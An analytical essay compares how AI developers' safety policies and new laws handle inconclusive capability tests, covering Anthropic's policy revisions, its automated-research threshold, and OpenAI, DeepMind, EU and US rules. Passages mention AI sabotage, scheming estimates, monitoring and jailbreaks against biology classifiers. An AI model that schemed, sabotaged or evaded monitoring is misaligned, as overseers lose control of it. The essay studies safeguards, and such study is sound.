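Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations set a demanding standard for models that reach CB-1. The developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for CB-1, but says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations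 unilaterally.

Under the policy, a safety argument about sabotage by the AI itself may still "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer is supposed to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months on its released models and some internal ones. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, states whether it believes it has crossed the relevant threshold, and explains why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on how dangerous other companies' models are, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

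Version 3.4 no longer requires Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous when it is unclear whether the model has crossed a threshold. The company can report that uncertainty and still conclude that the overall risk is acceptable. It still takes the precaution in biology, where it classifies its strongest models as CB-1 unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary, but it could stop doing so without breaking its policy.

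The reports have brought some benefits. Mowshowitz was sceptical of them at first but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic disclosed a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The reports revealed, for example, that the contractors' platforms had gone eleven months without monitors, which a threshold decision about one model would not have shown. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also values the reports for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

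The same is true of the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with those of its bug bounties from April to September. The goal was clear and checkable, but Anthropic both set it and judged whether it had been met.

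Outside review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated AI research threshold and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. A heavily redacted report about biological weapons would not trigger it. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

Anthropic's promises to delay now depend on its competitors' positions. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it has a strong safety argument. If all its rivals have strong safety arguments of their own, it will match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to release would be greatest. For other circumstances, the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing.

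### The automated-research threshold, reworded and then met

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. In 2025 the threshold had two levels, and a model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

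Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. The difference mattered because in Anthropic's staff survey that February, the median estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by 100%. Under the productivity reading, the company would arguably already have been at the threshold.

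In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, so normal progress is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, making progress 81-fold. In July, version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend would not show.

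These changes made the threshold harder to reach, yet Anthropic declared it met within months. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it decided this "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold itself. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

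Outside reviewers had already found the question very close. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up in progress from figures in the private version of the August risk report. In the policy's example, that would mean 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold. Probably no one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

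The main weakness of waiting for test results is that they arrive after the research that produced them, and acting on a forecast avoids this. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because Anthropic withheld its predictions for future models and the filing does not give the size or date of the acceleration the company expects. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications". It is also unclear whether the decision makes outside review compulsory, since the policy requires review when a particular model crosses the threshold, and this decision concerned models that did not yet exist.

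On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the pause was to let safety and security measures keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy did not clearly require this costly step, which by itself does little about automated research inside the company.

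### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, gives its quick tests "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results and can ask for deeper testing. When the evidence on ChatGPT agent and later GPT-5.3-Codex was inconclusive, OpenAI applied the safeguards for High capability. The outcome was the same as under Anthropic's 2025 policy, but OpenAI described it as a precaution it had chosen. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

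Google DeepMind accounts for uncertainty by setting early-warning levels below its capability levels. These provide a real safety margin like the one in the invented example, and they have the same drawback, since harmless models will trigger them too.

Google's framework has also used the term "safety case" most directly. The February 2025 version, quoted in Collman, Rogero and Brewer's critique *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, allows general release only after a company body finds the safety case adequate for each capability level the model has reached. Such a safety case has to rest on safeguards, since the model already has the capability. A model below every level needs no safety case, so the inability argument gets less scrutiny, even though a mistake in it would go unnoticed.

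### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it divide each major risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must include a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is still acceptable with that margin.

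The developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision in detail, describes the margin, and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. This report contains most of the parts of a safety case as Buhl and colleagues describe it, including an expiry condition, though the Code does not prescribe the format. The Code also lets the developer set the tiers and the size of the margin. In the invented example, limits of 52 and 70 points could both count as leaving a margin below a danger line of 80, and the regulator would have to argue about which margin was enough.

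California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much less demanding. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they set thresholds, assess models against them and apply safeguards. The law sets no thresholds or margins, and it does not forbid the release of a model whose danger nobody can rule out. If a company's framework promised to treat such models as dangerous, the company would have to keep that promise, but it could change the framework by publishing the revision and its reasons. Anthropic complies with such laws through a separate document, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

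New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same size limits. Under amendments agreed by the governor and the legislature, developers must describe their measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe only their "approach". They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

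The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature pass amendments removing the ban. A developer accused of breaking the ban would have needed something very like a safety case, although the ban did not require one by name.

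A similar ban has since appeared in a proposal for federal law. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft for Congress, obtained by Politico, that would let the government block models threatening more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures, but only to decide what developers must assess and report.

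The effect of such a rule would depend on whether the government had to prove the threat or developers had to disprove it. The government would face the same inconclusive biology tests as the companies and would rarely succeed before an attack. Few developers could disprove the threat for a leading model without relying on their safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger depends partly on whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". It is harder to legislate for inconclusive tests, because a test can be inconclusive without anything looking wrong.

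| Text | What the developer must do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Treat the model as above it |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Report its view of the thresholds and the overall risk | No fixed consequence |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Add safeguards once it judges a model to be High | Has chosen to treat models as High |
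| Google DeepMind | Respond when a model reaches a warning level | Prepare and keep testing |
| EU Code of Practice | Justify the risk as acceptable, with a safety margin | Do not proceed unless the margin covers the doubt |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | Whatever the framework provides |

### Whether the frameworks claim too much confidence

In a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that company frameworks treat a test result as if it were the model's real ability. They illustrate this by adding words to the companies' sentences, for example inserting "we believe" into Anthropic's statement that its ASL-2 protections were appropriate for all its current models. They found no framework that dealt adequately with the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and none that explained how to estimate the probability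 of disaster.

They compare this with the petroleum industry, which investigates accidents and near misses partly to document previously unknown risks, and with NASA, which publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop. They also point out an inconsistency in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Anthropic promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk, yet it left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand it well enough.

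The policy versions that Collman and colleagues reviewed are now old, dating from December 2023 for OpenAI and early 2025 for Anthropic and Google. Anthropic has since begun to publish some numbers. When multiplied together, its August 2026 estimates for novel biological weapons give a range whose high end is 400 times its low end. The range shows how little the company knows, as Collman and colleagues wanted, but it also weakens their proposal because it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to release a model. They answer that even a guess is worth writing down, because other people can then dispute it. That seems right, provided that nobody mistakes the guess for a measurement.

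### Whether companies could produce strong safety cases in time

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts that companies will ever write the safety cases that matter most. He asks whether a developer could show that AI able to outperform top human experts at essentially all mental work had a total chance of causing an existential catastrophe below about 0.25%. If such AI arrives within four years, he thinks the chance of a developer showing this is below 20%.

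Two obstacles are security against the most capable states and scheming. Greenblatt thinks that even unusually favorable evidence might only lower the estimated chance that a model was scheming to about 3%. The developer would then need other evidence strong enough to cut the risk another twelvefold. He thinks monitoring and restrictions might reduce the risk tenfold, but sees perhaps a 40% chance that the company couldn't achieve this and stay competitive.

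He also expects companies to go ahead without the safety case, because waiting for one could take many years. He does not think a relatively careful company should always wait, since it could use its own models to reduce the dangers from others. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy later gave much the same reason for refusing to commit unilaterally to the industry standard.

Greenblatt's estimate has little bearing on narrower safety cases, such as one showing that a novice cannot get past a set of monitors. It does suggest that if a company will release its model either way, a plain risk estimate may be more useful than a safety case. Anthropic's risk reports provide roughly this kind of estimate. Anthropic's November pause is some evidence that a leading company will give up a lot for safety, but it is weak evidence against Greenblatt's prediction because stopping general release is a smaller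 sacrifice than stopping development.

### Whether thresholds bind anyone

Critics of the February rewrite saw it as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that people had relied on the earlier version when making important decisions. GovAI replies that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

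Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one. He objects to how easily they do it, especially when a new model is about to cross a threshold. Anthropic reworded CB-2 two weeks before it released Mythos 5, the model that the new wording affected most. The AI research threshold is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic tightened its definition twice and then declared that the threshold had been met.

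Each change to the policy needs the board's approval after consultation with the trust, and Anthropic publishes a record of what it altered. Outsiders can therefore see when a threshold changes, but the company can still change it. A waiting period would be a stronger protection, under which a looser definition could apply only to models that the company had not yet begun to test.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

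The proposal for intermediate warning levels in biology starts from an imbalance in the evidence companies require. A company needs signs that a model can help with nearly the whole process of making a weapon to conclude that it has reached CB-2, but can point to a single missing step to conclude that it has not. Because no ethical experiment can test the whole process, at least one step will nearly always remain in doubt.

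The proposal keeps CB-1 and CB-2 as firm limits and adds levels between them that depend on partial progress. Possible measures include how long people take to finish a task with the model and how much a human has to correct its work. Knowledge and practical execution might be measured separately. The company would decide in advance which protections each result requires. If there were then evidence of partial progress, the company would have to act or justify not acting.

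The crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5 shows how this might work. The graders' estimates imply that the model cut the time needed by a factor of 20 to 48, assuming an eight-hour working day. A warning level set at a tenfold saving would have required the extra biology filters that Anthropic added voluntarily. But a company that expected to cross the level could hire more conservative graders.

Small trials are a further problem. In Anthropic's protocol trials, biologists averaged fewer critical failures with Claude Opus 4.5 (5.6) than with the newer Opus 4.6 (6.6), so only the older model would have triggered a warning level set at six failures. Adding warning levels also creates more chances for false alarms and more definitions that a company could reword.

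Anthropic's 2025 policy did something similar outside biology, using software tasks that take a person two to eight hours as a checkpoint for automated research. If a model could do a wide range of these tasks, Anthropic would start testing for the full threshold and aim to have stronger security nearly ready, but the model would not count as dangerous on that basis. Version 3.4 of the policy has no such checkpoint, though it says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter protections may be sensible.

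The idea is most promising where the protection is cheap and a false alarm does little harm, as with an outside review, a larger trial or a filter on a narrow set of questions. For example, a noisy result from ten biologists is a good reason to recruit another fifty, even though it is a poor basis for withholding a model.
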